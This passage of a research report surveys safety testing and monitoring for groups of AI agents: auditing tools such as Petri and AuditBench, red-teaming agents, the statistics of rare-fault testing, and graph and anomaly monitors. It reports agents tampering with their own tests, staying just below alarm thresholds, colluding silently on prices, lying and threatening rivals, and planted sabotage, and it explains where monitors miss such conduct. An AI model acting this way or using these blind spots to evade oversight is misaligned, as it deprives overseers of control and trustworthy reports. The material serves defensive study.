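where P is the probability of detection, D is the deposit, f is the share of it that the agent forfeits and G is the gain from breaking the rules. Say the six firms sold 3,000 pallets at the higher price. The extra €27 per pallet comes to €81,000, or €13,500 for each firm. If each firm has deposited €20,000, would lose all of it and has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected loss is €10,000, so price-fixing still pays. The exchange could demand deposits of more than €27,000, which would burden honest firms as well. Or it could improve its monitoring, since at a 70% chance of detection the expected loss from the original deposit rises to €14,000. In practice, nobody knows the probability of detecting silent collusion, so the exchange would have to guess.

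### Agents that stay just below the limit

If the exchange's alarm goes off whenever prices rise by 2% in a week, agents may learn to raise them by 1.9%. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to find fixed thresholds and stay just below them. They propose keeping the trigger conditions secret and changing them over time, just as financial auditors do not announce what they will check. They would also withhold details of the monitoring system from every agent in the market.

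Simulations provide some evidence that the problem is real. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes a simulated market in which software estimates how likely each deal is to be harmful. Toxicity, the average estimate for accepted deals, was 0.353 in a market with three "threshold dancers", agents programmed to stay just within the rules, compared with 0.300 in a market with no controls. The dancers' market also produced the most total value of the seven simulated, so an operator who looked only at earnings would have judged it a success. The comparison is rough, though, because the two markets had different numbers and types of agents. The paper is also unclear about the limit the dancers exploited, since it lists a freeze threshold of 0.80 for this market but discusses the result as if the threshold were about 0.35.

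In a related experiment by Aiersilan and Savitt, an agent that repeatedly optimised itself cut its costs by 98% and still passed every pass-or-fail check, but graded measures showed that its quality had declined. This supports the DeepMind proposal to use graded measures, which have no single threshold that an agent can aim to just meet. Aiersilan and Savitt did not test the other half of the proposal, hiding the measures from the agent.

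They also report that strict controls reduced the market's total value by 40% without making it safer. However, the strictly controlled market contained an adversarial agent and an extra opportunist that the uncontrolled one lacked, so the controls may have made up for the worse agents. The experiments that changed one setting at a time are more informative. Toxicity was lowest, at 0.300, when the circuit breaker froze agents at a threshold of 0.35. It was about 0.33 with both a stricter threshold of 0.20 and a looser one of 0.50, and the stricter setting reduced the market's value by almost two-thirds. An operator could therefore do harm by being too cautious. Random audits made almost no difference, but most of these agents followed fixed scripts, so audits couldn't have deterred them.

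Secret triggers also have drawbacks. A haulier that loses its deposit will want to know which rule its agent broke, and the exchange will find it hard to defend the penalty if it won't explain its test. *Institutional AI* (2026) instead describes a framework that publishes all its rules and their consequences in advance and uses software to punish forbidden actions. An exchange could partly combine the two approaches by publishing its ban on price-fixing and hiding only the statistical test for it. But secrecy can also make the monitor a target, as it did with the scorer that OpenAI's agents imagined.

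### Whether safer agents can compete

Safety checks use computing power and slow agents down, so a careful agent will usually cost more than a careless one. If customers can't tell them apart, they will choose the cheaper one. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge higher prices. They also want insurers to charge the owners of risky agents more, which would narrow the cost gap.

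Whether customers would pay for a certificate depends on who suffers when an agent misbehaves. A manufacturer may pay extra for a haulage agent that is unlikely to lose its goods, but it has no such reason to pay for one that is unlikely to harm strangers. A certificate's worth is also hard to judge. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the risks of a complex task cannot always be estimated in advance, and an agent with latent misbehaviour could pass the tests.

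A market could avoid the problem by requiring certificates from everyone. Reid and colleagues favour compulsory rules in the similar case of shared resources, because an organisation whose agents limit their use soon loses out to those whose agents don't. Customers could still leave for a cheaper market that doesn't require certificates. The DeepMind plan includes international standards partly for this reason, though the plan has no way to make countries adopt them.

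### Separating powers among agents

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes changing how multi-agent systems divide authority. In most of them, nothing prevents one agent from planning a task, carrying it out and judging the result, which Ruan calls a logic monopoly. Developers often assign these roles to different agents through written instructions, but a manipulated agent can ignore them. Ruan would have the infrastructure enforce three separate branches. Legislation defines the task and its limits, execution does the work inside secure hardware, and adjudication checks the result before anyone can release it or do anything irreversible. Every agent would go through the same checks, so none could gain an advantage over careful rivals by skipping them.

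Ruan also argues that companies can't achieve this through separate contracts with one another. A thousand companies would need 499,500 contracts to cover every pair, and no pair could see a pattern that runs across the whole market, such as the price-fixing on the freight exchange.

*AgentCity*, the companion paper, assigns the branches differently. Agents vote on the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge disputes. People also write the basic rules, which the agents can't change. Before anyone evaluates an agent's work, the agent must submit a code calculated from its full record, so that it can't rewrite the record later. If an agent's behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern, software freezes the agent without waiting for a human decision. A panel of at least five people then decides whether to lift the freeze or penalise the owner. Each panel member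 also puts down a deposit, which a two-thirds majority can take away.

These rules address some of what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents tampered with their own test. They would not stop an agent from falsifying its record as it works. They would also do little about the hauliers' agents, which each stayed in their role and never judged their own work. Ruan and Zhang say their design is not guaranteed to detect groups that coordinate below its thresholds, so it has the same weakness as the DeepMind plan.

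The evidence for the separation of powers is no better. Ruan describes the first paper as a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its one case study, on international payments, is a design exercise. The paper comes from the NetX Foundation, which has a financial interest in the idea because it promotes its own digital token as part of the system. Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial, that adds the branches in stages to show which ones help. But it simulates the human judges, so it can't show how real people would cope with the workload. They also calculate that, under their default settings, *AgentCity* would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so the people in charge would have to change the fees or the payments to keep it running.

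## How does one AI system test another, and what does it find?

The DeepMind plan needs AI systems that can find faults in other AI systems. Researchers have been building such testers since 2022, mostly to test one model at a time. The testers are fast and often find faults that researchers have planted. They also miss many, and some of their best evidence goes unnoticed until a person reads the transcripts.

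### From generated questions to auditing agents

At first, people tested language models by attacking them by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published 38,961 attacks by human testers. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, so finding faults by hand was likely to take more work as models grew.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used language models instead of people to test a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. Gopher also wrote the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model flagged the offensive answers. Today's AI testers follow the same basic design. From a one-line prompt for a list of things to ask someone, Gopher produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer.

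The generated questions were also offensive less often than human ones, at 2.3% of Gopher's first batch compared with 36% of a set written by paid testers. The testers more often tried to provoke the chatbot, while Gopher's questions showed that the chatbot could also turn offensive without provocation. Perez and colleagues therefore saw automatic testing as an addition to human testing.

In most of those tests, the chatbot gave one reply to one question. But an agent may misbehave only on the twentieth step of a task, after opening a particular file, so the testing system has had to become an agent too. An auditing agent is an AI agent that designs and runs tests on another model and reports what it finds. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source version. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell reported in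 *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Consider again the refund agent that refuses valid claims once its instructions mention a savings target. With the current version, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, a test of that agent would go roughly as follows:

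1. A researcher chooses a suspected behaviour, here the refusal of valid refunds to save money.
2. The researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes the scenario in ordinary language. It might mention an online shop, a quarterly savings target and a customer whose kettle arrived broken.
3. The auditing agent, or auditor, invents the rest. It writes the target's instructions, plays the customer and makes up what the shop's order database returns when the target looks something up.
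4. The target handles the claim over as many as 30 turns. If it pays at once, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, such as a more expensive kettle.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, with written reasons that cite particular messages.
6. The researcher reads the worst transcripts and revises the scenario. Taking out the savings target, for example, would show whether it caused the refusals.
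7. If the result holds up, the researcher passes it to the people who can retrain the model or restrict its use.

It is hard to make an auditor test well. Early versions gave up after a single refusal, or kept pushing until the target gave in, which shows only that the target yields to pressure. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know. A target that then contacted the authorities might just have been following the hint. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to reduce these problems, but calls the result imperfect.

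Judges make mistakes as well. Anthropic has the judge copy out the relevant passages before writing a summary, which reduces the number of invented details. When five models judged the same transcripts, GPT-5 rated three models from its own developer, OpenAI, as less misaligned than the other judges did. When one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Average scores also depend on which scenarios the researcher included, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

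In its first published trial, Petri ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models and found faults that nobody had planted. Some scenarios placed a model as an agent inside an invented company and hid signs of wrongdoing among its files. Several models tried to report their employer to outsiders, some even when the files made clear that the conduct was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly role-playing in response to what resembled a story about a scandal.

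Petri's developers have tried to make the tests more lifelike, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves. It also moved the temptations later in the conversation, among routine material. Some models then never noticed the temptations, so a transcript without misbehaviour might not show that the target had resisted them.

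Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* tests a model inside the real software that its coding agents use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code for building its scenarios. Their realism score, which reflects how hard it is to tell a test transcript from a real one, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking hardly changed, which suggests that the less realistic tests hadn't been badly misleading about that behaviour.

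According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Petri's companion tool Bloom generates test scenarios and scoring scales from a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as self-preservation. Different descriptions produce different tests, so Meridian Labs asks researchers to cite the full description with any result. In 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but much better at varying a person's idea. If that is still true, Bloom will mostly produce variations on behaviours that people already suspect.

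### What auditors find when the answer is known

Testing ordinary models with Petri shows which faults it finds, but not how many it misses. To measure this, researchers plant a fault and see whether an auditor finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made this a game in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to uncover it. An AI auditor can play the same game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas human players can't replay it once they know the answer.

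Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how three AI auditors did in such tests in 2025. An investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may overstate the investigator's ability, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

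Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The remaining agent, a forerunner of Petri, held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

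Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Further training taught all of them not to confess. The auditor, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every attempt with ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model decided that any of the ten was right. Its success rate depended heavily on what it had besides ordinary chat:

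| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that starts many answers for the target to continue | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write what its users might say | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gives the target many plain texts to continue | 58.0% |

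Petri did badly partly because its standard scenarios mostly offer chances for serious sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours were of that kind. It still helped with some behaviours. With Petri's results, the auditor recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. But it recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts, down from 60.

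Ordinary chat was enough for the auditor to expose models that flattered everyone. It struggled with behaviours that need a particular trigger, because it can't identify a behaviour it has never seen. One model gave gushing feedback to Anthropic employees and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor caught it by having the model write messages that its users might send. In several, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and when the auditor sent these messages back, the model responded with lavish praise.

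Better tools did not always help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced clear evidence of a hidden behaviour when they tested the tools separately, yet hardly improved the auditor's results. The auditor often used such a tool five or ten times and then went back to chatting. At other times it followed a false lead, or saw the behaviour and took it for a harmless quirk. Tests of the tools alone will therefore overestimate what an auditing agent can find, which is a reason to test the agent with all its tools in place.

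Success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. It did much worse on models that had learned from sample conversations, and had almost no advantage over ordinary chat when those models had also been trained not to confess. OpenAI's agents seem to have learned their message-board habit through practice and rewards, so faults like theirs may resemble the harder cases.

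These figures could be too low or too high for real audits. A stronger model would probably make a better auditor. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous, and all 56 models had a hidden behavior. The test therefore doesn't penalize an auditor for suspecting every model, and *AuditBench* can't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent one.

A smaller experiment did include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then spent up to two hours reviewing the results and identified all five correctly.

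Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, one of which had even written in its chain of thought that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The judge had nearly always flagged this evidence, but its scores for those transcripts had little effect on averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An overseer who watches only the average scores of a group of agents could miss a saboteur in the same way.

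None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what they were doing, which made the test easier. But the two harmless versions were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic sells, so the saboteurs stood out less. Treutlein and colleagues think Petri would have caught all three by itself if they had been compared with an ordinary Claude model.

### How many tests are enough

AI testers can run far more tests than people can. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a 2026 paper from Dreadnode, a security firm, in which one operator told an agent in plain language what to try. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout and reported that 85% of them succeeded.

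The speed is more convincing than the success rate. Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. Kimi 2.5 both made the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Dreadnode chose it partly because other models refused the work. Dreadnode did not compare the agent with expert human testers, and a co-author of the paper says skilled people are still better at finding new kinds of attack. A full assessment would also take days. Help Net Security adds that some reported weaknesses will be the judge's mistakes, so people have to sort through the results.

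Even at this speed, rare faults are difficult to find by chance. Suppose a tester picks scenarios at random, and a share p of all possible scenarios triggers the fault. The probability of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one scenario in 10,000 triggers the fault, the tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At Dreadnode's pace, that would take between five and six days of continuous testing. With 1,000 tests, the chance is less than 10%.

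A clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1,000 random tests find no fault, the tester can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs in less than about 0.3% of cases, because a fault with that rate would go undetected in all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty. An agent that handles a million cases a day could pass these tests and still fail nearly 3,000 times a day.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they don't affect one another, and that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses 30% of failures, the tester needs about 43,000 tests instead of 30,000. The second assumption failed in AISI's July tests, where what one agent left behind influenced later runs.

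Adaptive search can do much better because it uses the result of each test to choose the next. Say the refund agent refuses a claim only for one particular combination of savings target, price, type of customer and time of the month. If each of these four details has ten possible settings, one combination in 10,000 triggers the refusal. If the agent also becomes slightly more reluctant with each correct setting, a tester can vary one detail at a time and find the combination in at most 40 tests. But if the agent behaves normally until all four details are right, the earlier tests provide no clues and the tester has to guess. This is close to the worst case that Franco and Gershenson describe.

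Perez and colleagues showed both a benefit and a drawback of adaptive search. They trained Gopher to write questions that would draw offensive answers, and the share that succeeded rose from 3.7% to over 40%. But the trained Gopher mostly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", usually in some version of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With a setting that kept Gopher closer to its original style, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of the paid testers.

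The 40% figure also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get an offensive answer, because Gopher had searched for the questions most likely to produce one. Unlike 1,000 random tests, an adaptive search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. A developer needs both adaptive and random testing to find rare triggers and estimate how often users will encounter a fault.

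### Tests of whole groups

Testing groups of agents takes many more tests. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Running 30,000 random tests on every pair would take 5.7 million tests, or almost three years at Dreadnode's pace, and the triples would need another 34.2 million. Testers can run many tests at once, and they can run fewer when some agents are identical, since twenty agents of four types form only ten kinds of pair. But two copies of a model with different instructions or histories may behave differently, which limits how many tests can be skipped.

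A more practical method is to put a whole group into a situation where something could go wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such tests on Claude models. The clearest test compares a group with a single agent that has the same information. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but each agent also has facts of its own that should change the decision.

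A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. The agents either didn't share the deciding facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. Someone who had tested only single agents would have expected every group to do well.

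In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. This is the same silent price-fixing as in the freight exchange example, and nobody had told the agents to cooperate. The experiment shows that such collusion is possible, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it happened.

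Agents can also do damage without cooperating. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents all adopted the same tactic of repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but the group made the system nearly useless.

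Anthropic also ran the experiment that Anderson describes, in which agents fought over which programming language to use for the same code. It tested each model in 120 four-hour runs with three agents each. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. But Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and a judge that scored only the outcome would have given those runs the top score.

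Groups can also have different abilities from single agents. In the search for software flaws that Anderson cites, coordinated agents did about as well as independent ones in the core code of 15 projects, but the two searches had only 12 flaws in common. The 45 coordinated agents shared a forum, chose where to look and built tools for particular kinds of flaw, while Anthropic assigned each independent agent a place to search. A developer that measures hacking ability with single agents could therefore estimate roughly how many flaws a group would find, but still miss most of those flaws.

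Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran all of these tests using Claude models. It expects agents from different companies, with different histories, to behave less alike than the copies of Claude in its experiments. Mixed groups might be less likely to fix prices by accident, but they might also get into more conflicts.

Group tests can expose side effects of training. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, Claude models formed cartels. According to Anderson, they also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behavior partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. A test of one agent's ability to withstand manipulation might have made that training look like a safety improvement.

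How a group of agents is organised also affects its safety. AgentBreeder, a 2025 project by Rosser and others, uses an evolutionary search to generate and compare ways of organising agents. Some of the resulting groups were less safe than the models they were built from, but others were more robust. Anderson also cites Shen and others, who found that organisations of agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone. The two results are compatible if most ways of organising agents make them behave worse and a few make them behave better. In that case, a developer would have to test the arrangement it plans to use, and test it again after changing who reports to whom.

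Few published evaluations do anything like this, as Anderson's search of system cards showed. The scenarios that Anthropic added to Petri in January include collusion between agents, but Petri tests one target at a time, and the auditor simulates everyone else in the scenario. Such a test can show whether an agent would accept an invitation to collude, but not whether a thousand copies of that agent would think of colluding on their own, or what they could do together if they did.

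## How can monitors detect misbehaviour across many agents?

Testers can't try every group of agents in every situation, so deployed groups also need monitoring. As far as Anderson knows, every monitoring scheme now in use tracks agents individually, so it can miss harm that results from their combined actions. Researchers have built prototypes that monitor a whole group at once, but have mostly tested them on faults they staged themselves.

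### From logs to an alert

Suppose an electricity supplier has 45 agents that answer customers' questions. Each agent can look up customer records, issue credits and send messages to the other agents. A monitor for the whole group would work in five steps:

1. The supplier's software logs every look-up, credit and message, with the time and the agent's identifier.
2. The monitor turns the log into an interaction graph, with agents and tools as nodes, and messages and uses of tools as edges between them.
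3. Over several ordinary weeks, the monitor learns a baseline. It might find that an agent looks up 200 records a day on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 40.
4. The monitor scores each departure from the baseline. The simplest score is z = (x − m) / s, where x is today's figure, m is the average and s is the standard deviation. An agent that looks up 340 records scores 3.5.
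5. The monitor compares the score with thresholds. Above 3 it might alert a person, and above 5 it might cut off the agent's access to the records.

Alarm thresholds have to allow for how many scores the monitor calculates. In the experiment in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a group of agents discusses two options for four rounds and then votes, while some members have secret instructions to push the worse option. The monitor scores every agent in every round, so a group of five gets 20 scores. If each score had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, and the scores were independent, 18% of innocent discussions would set off an alarm. The experiment therefore sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of innocent discussions raises an alarm.

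The last step also depends on when the monitor sees the action. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, companies that develop advanced AI use offline monitoring for the agents they run internally. A monitor model reads transcripts after the agents have acted, and people review the ones it flags. This gives the monitor time to read a whole transcript, but offline monitoring can't stop a customer's data from leaving the company. To prevent that, a monitor has to judge each action just before the agent carries it out.

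A monitor may miss misbehaviour that was already present when it learned its baseline. OpenAI's agents had begun to leave notes in the package store during training, so a monitor that learned its baseline in June 2026 might have treated those notes as normal traffic.

### Anomalies in nodes, edges and paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an email assistant to show how a graph lets a monitor look for trouble in three places. One agent in the assistant sorts incoming mail, another summarises it and a third writes replies. The agents have tools for receiving mail, sending mail and checking the user's calendar.

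A node anomaly is something wrong with what one agent or tool does. For example, the reply-writing agent might ask for appointment details it doesn't need. An edge anomaly is something wrong with what passes between two nodes, such as a message that changes another agent's task without authority. A path anomaly is a series of steps that are harmful together even if each one is acceptable. For example, the assistant is allowed to check the calendar and to answer a stranger's email, but if it checks the calendar and then replies, the stranger may learn when the user is away.

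A monitor by He and colleagues draws one graph of every interaction the system's design allows and another of the interactions recorded in the live logs. One ready-made model checks agents and tools for signs of manipulation, and another checks whether the messages between them stay on task. The monitor also compares each path with a library of dangerous paths. If a path matches but no agent, tool or message has been flagged, the monitor checks them all again with a lower threshold for suspicion. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person.

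The monitor needs this second check because dangerous and harmless paths can look the same. In the email assistant, the sorting agent hands some ordinary mail straight to the reply writer. He et al. also list that hand-over as a sign of attack, so the monitor can tell the two apart only by checking the content of the messages.

A language model drafts the library from a description of the system, and security experts correct it. He and colleagues considered treating every unfamiliar path as an attack, but rejected this because it would cause too many false alarms. The monitor can therefore miss a dangerous path that nobody has thought of. Spera's method of calculating what a group can do has the same weakness, since someone has to write the list of rules. Regular log reviews are supposed to add new paths to the library, but this helps only after an attack has happened once.

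The way a group of agents is organised affects how easy it is to monitor. If agents always work in the same order, a departure from that order is easy to notice and trace to the agent responsible. If a central agent hands out tasks, the order changes from job to job, and the monitor has to reconstruct it each time. Shared memory is even harder to monitor, because an agent can write a false entry that does no harm until another agent reads it much later. A monitor that keeps no record of finished jobs would fail to link the harm to the earlier entry.

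He and colleagues tested the design only with staged attacks on the email assistant and on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which a central agent directs others that read files, browse the web and run code. They report that their monitor detected the attacks, but there were too few to estimate how often it would catch a real one. They also claim that it can detect collusion, but both case studies start with a malicious request from outside, so neither tests whether the monitor would notice agents that begin to collude by themselves.

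### Learning what is normal

Alternatively, software can learn the normal pattern from examples, so nobody has to list dangerous patterns. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Because the autoencoder is trained only on ordinary runs, it rebuilds those accurately and does worse on unusual ones. The size of the error serves as the anomaly score.

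One detector uses figures such as how long each agent ran, how much text it processed and how many tools it used. Another uses what the agents wrote. A combined detector uses compressed versions of both kinds of data.

The researchers tried the detectors on seven applications, including a trip planner and a team of estate-agent assistants. They recorded over 2,000 ordinary runs of each application, then tested the detectors on 200 more, half of which contained a fault. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge the same logs. The table gives the results for the applications built on one of the two software platforms they used:

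| Fault | Combined detector: true positives | Combined detector: false positives | GPT-4o judge: true positives | GPT-4o judge: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Social bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions from a user | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information planted in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

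The combined detector did best on the web-page attack, which sent agents into loops and so changed how long they ran. It failed on the planted information, flagging normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. Poisoning a database changes what agents write much more than how long they take.

Solomon and colleagues report an average accuracy of 75% and an average false positive rate of 27% for the combined detector, and call it the most stable of the three. Averaged in the same way, their results for the text-only detector are slightly better, with an accuracy of 77% and a false positive rate of 25%.

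The detector's main advantage is speed. It took 0.057 seconds to reach a decision, about 148 times faster than the quickest method that used a language model, so an operator could use it to check every run. A language model can then review the runs it flags. In tests, this review removed about 60% of the false positives, but the model often mistook deliberate attacks for ordinary errors.

Real use would be harder than these tests. Solomon and colleagues set the alarm threshold using labelled examples of faults, which an operator facing a new kind of misbehaviour wouldn't have. Replacing one of an application's tools can make the baseline outdated, though retraining takes only about five minutes on a graphics processor. Each log also covers a single run of one application. OpenAI's agents built their message board across many separate runs, so such a detector would have had to compare runs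 to detect it.

Badly set thresholds can cause false alarms and missed cases at the same time. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulation of 17 agents, seven of which had drifted from their normal behaviour. With well-chosen thresholds, the monitor gave all seven its most serious flag and cleared the other ten. An earlier, poorer estimate of normal variation had led it to flag three healthy agents. It had also given only a mild warning to one agent that had drifted, because that agent's threshold was more than twice as high as it should have been. The simulated agents varied independently, so the simulation did not test groups whose members influence each other.

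### Why separate monitors miss a shift in the whole group

Operators often have no single place to see a group's behaviour as a whole. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes displays that show each agent's tools separately. When one agent's work triggers another's, no single view shows the full chain. Even a simple count can be wrong when the information is split up like this.

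If each of the electricity supplier's 45 agents starts to look up 220 customer records a day instead of 200, and the standard deviation is 40, each has shifted by half a standard deviation. An agent reaches 220 on about 31% of ordinary days if its daily lookups are normally distributed, so nobody would investigate one that did. Together, however, the agents are opening 900 extra records a day.

If the monitor averages all 45 agents, the shift is much easier to see, because chance variations in different agents partly cancel out. The standard error, which is the typical chance variation in the average, is

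s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

where s is the standard deviation for one agent, n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between any two of them. If the agents vary independently, r is 0 and the standard error is about 6 records. The shift of 20 records is then 3.4 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, 45 separate monitors would raise at least one alarm on 24% of days with the shift and 6% of ordinary days. A person who investigated the alarm would find one agent with a busy day. A pooled monitor with a threshold of 3 standard errors would raise an alarm on 64% of days with the shift and about 0.1% of ordinary days.

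Agents in the same company rarely vary independently, though. For example, a cold spell brings more questions about heating bills, so all 45 agents look up more records. With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, the standard error rises to about 14 records, and the same shift is just 1.4 standard errors. The pooled monitor would catch it on about 6% of days. Adding agents barely helps, because the variation they share doesn't cancel out. Even with an unlimited number of agents, the shift would be less than 1.6 standard errors.

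If an operator overlooks the correlation and the supplier keeps the threshold it calculated for independent agents, the pooled alarm will go off on about one ordinary day in ten. People may soon learn to ignore it.

The supplier can reduce the correlation by adjusting for causes it knows about. For instance, counting look-ups per customer question would remove most of the effect of the cold spell. The supplier can also wait. Over ten days, the shift would grow to about 4.6 standard errors if the shared influences change from day to day, but by then the agents would have opened 9,000 extra records.

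Pooling doesn't replace monitoring each agent. If one agent shifts by five standard deviations and the others behave normally, the average moves by only 0.7 standard errors, even when the agents are independent. An average will also miss a change in which half the agents do more and half do less. A monitor would also have to track the spread of the figures and the links between agents.

Counts like these suit misbehaviour that repeats. But a harmful task can also be divided into parts that are all different. Makins and others, whom Anderson cites, found in experiments that monitoring each agent separately works less well when this happens.

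### Checking on a limited budget

Adding up look-ups takes almost no compute, but having a language model read every message takes a lot. *AgentSoV* (2026) points out that most monitoring tools either check fixed places or check every step. It treats choosing where to check as a sensor-placement problem, like deciding where to put a few gauges in a water network. It aims to choose the checks that leave the least uncertainty about where a fault began.

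Suppose eight agents pass a report down a line, and the final version contains an error. Checking every agent's output would take eight checks. If errors stay in the report once introduced, three permanent checks, after the second, fourth and sixth agents, can narrow the source to two agents. Someone who investigates afterwards and chooses each check based on the previous result can find the exact agent in three checks. This method works less well when several agents contribute to the harm, because the harm has no single starting point.

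*AgentSoV* also cites Kale and others, who found that where and how a monitor collects its observations can matter more than the strength of the model that reads them. An operator might therefore gain more from showing a weaker model the right part of the log than from using a stronger model.

The cheapest arrangement gives the model very little information. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a monitor that sends each message and tool call separately to GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The model's input doesn't identify the agent or include earlier events. The model returns a score from 0 to 1, and the software blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. This monitor can stop an obviously harmful command before it runs, but all of the electricity supplier's extra look-ups would pass. The software keeps all the scores, so an operator could later add them up by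 agent or by group and look for a pattern.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor's view depends on which records it receives. Each kind of record leaves something out:

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which files an agent opened and which commands it ran | Why the agent did so |
| Messages | Requests, plans and shared discoveries | Coordination without messages, or over a channel that nobody records |
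| Chain of thought | The reasons an agent writes down, including plans to cheat | Reasons it doesn't write down |
| Internal activations | Patterns inside the model that accompany certain behaviour | Behaviour unlike the examples used to build the detector |
| Network logs | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | The purpose of the exchange, and often its content |

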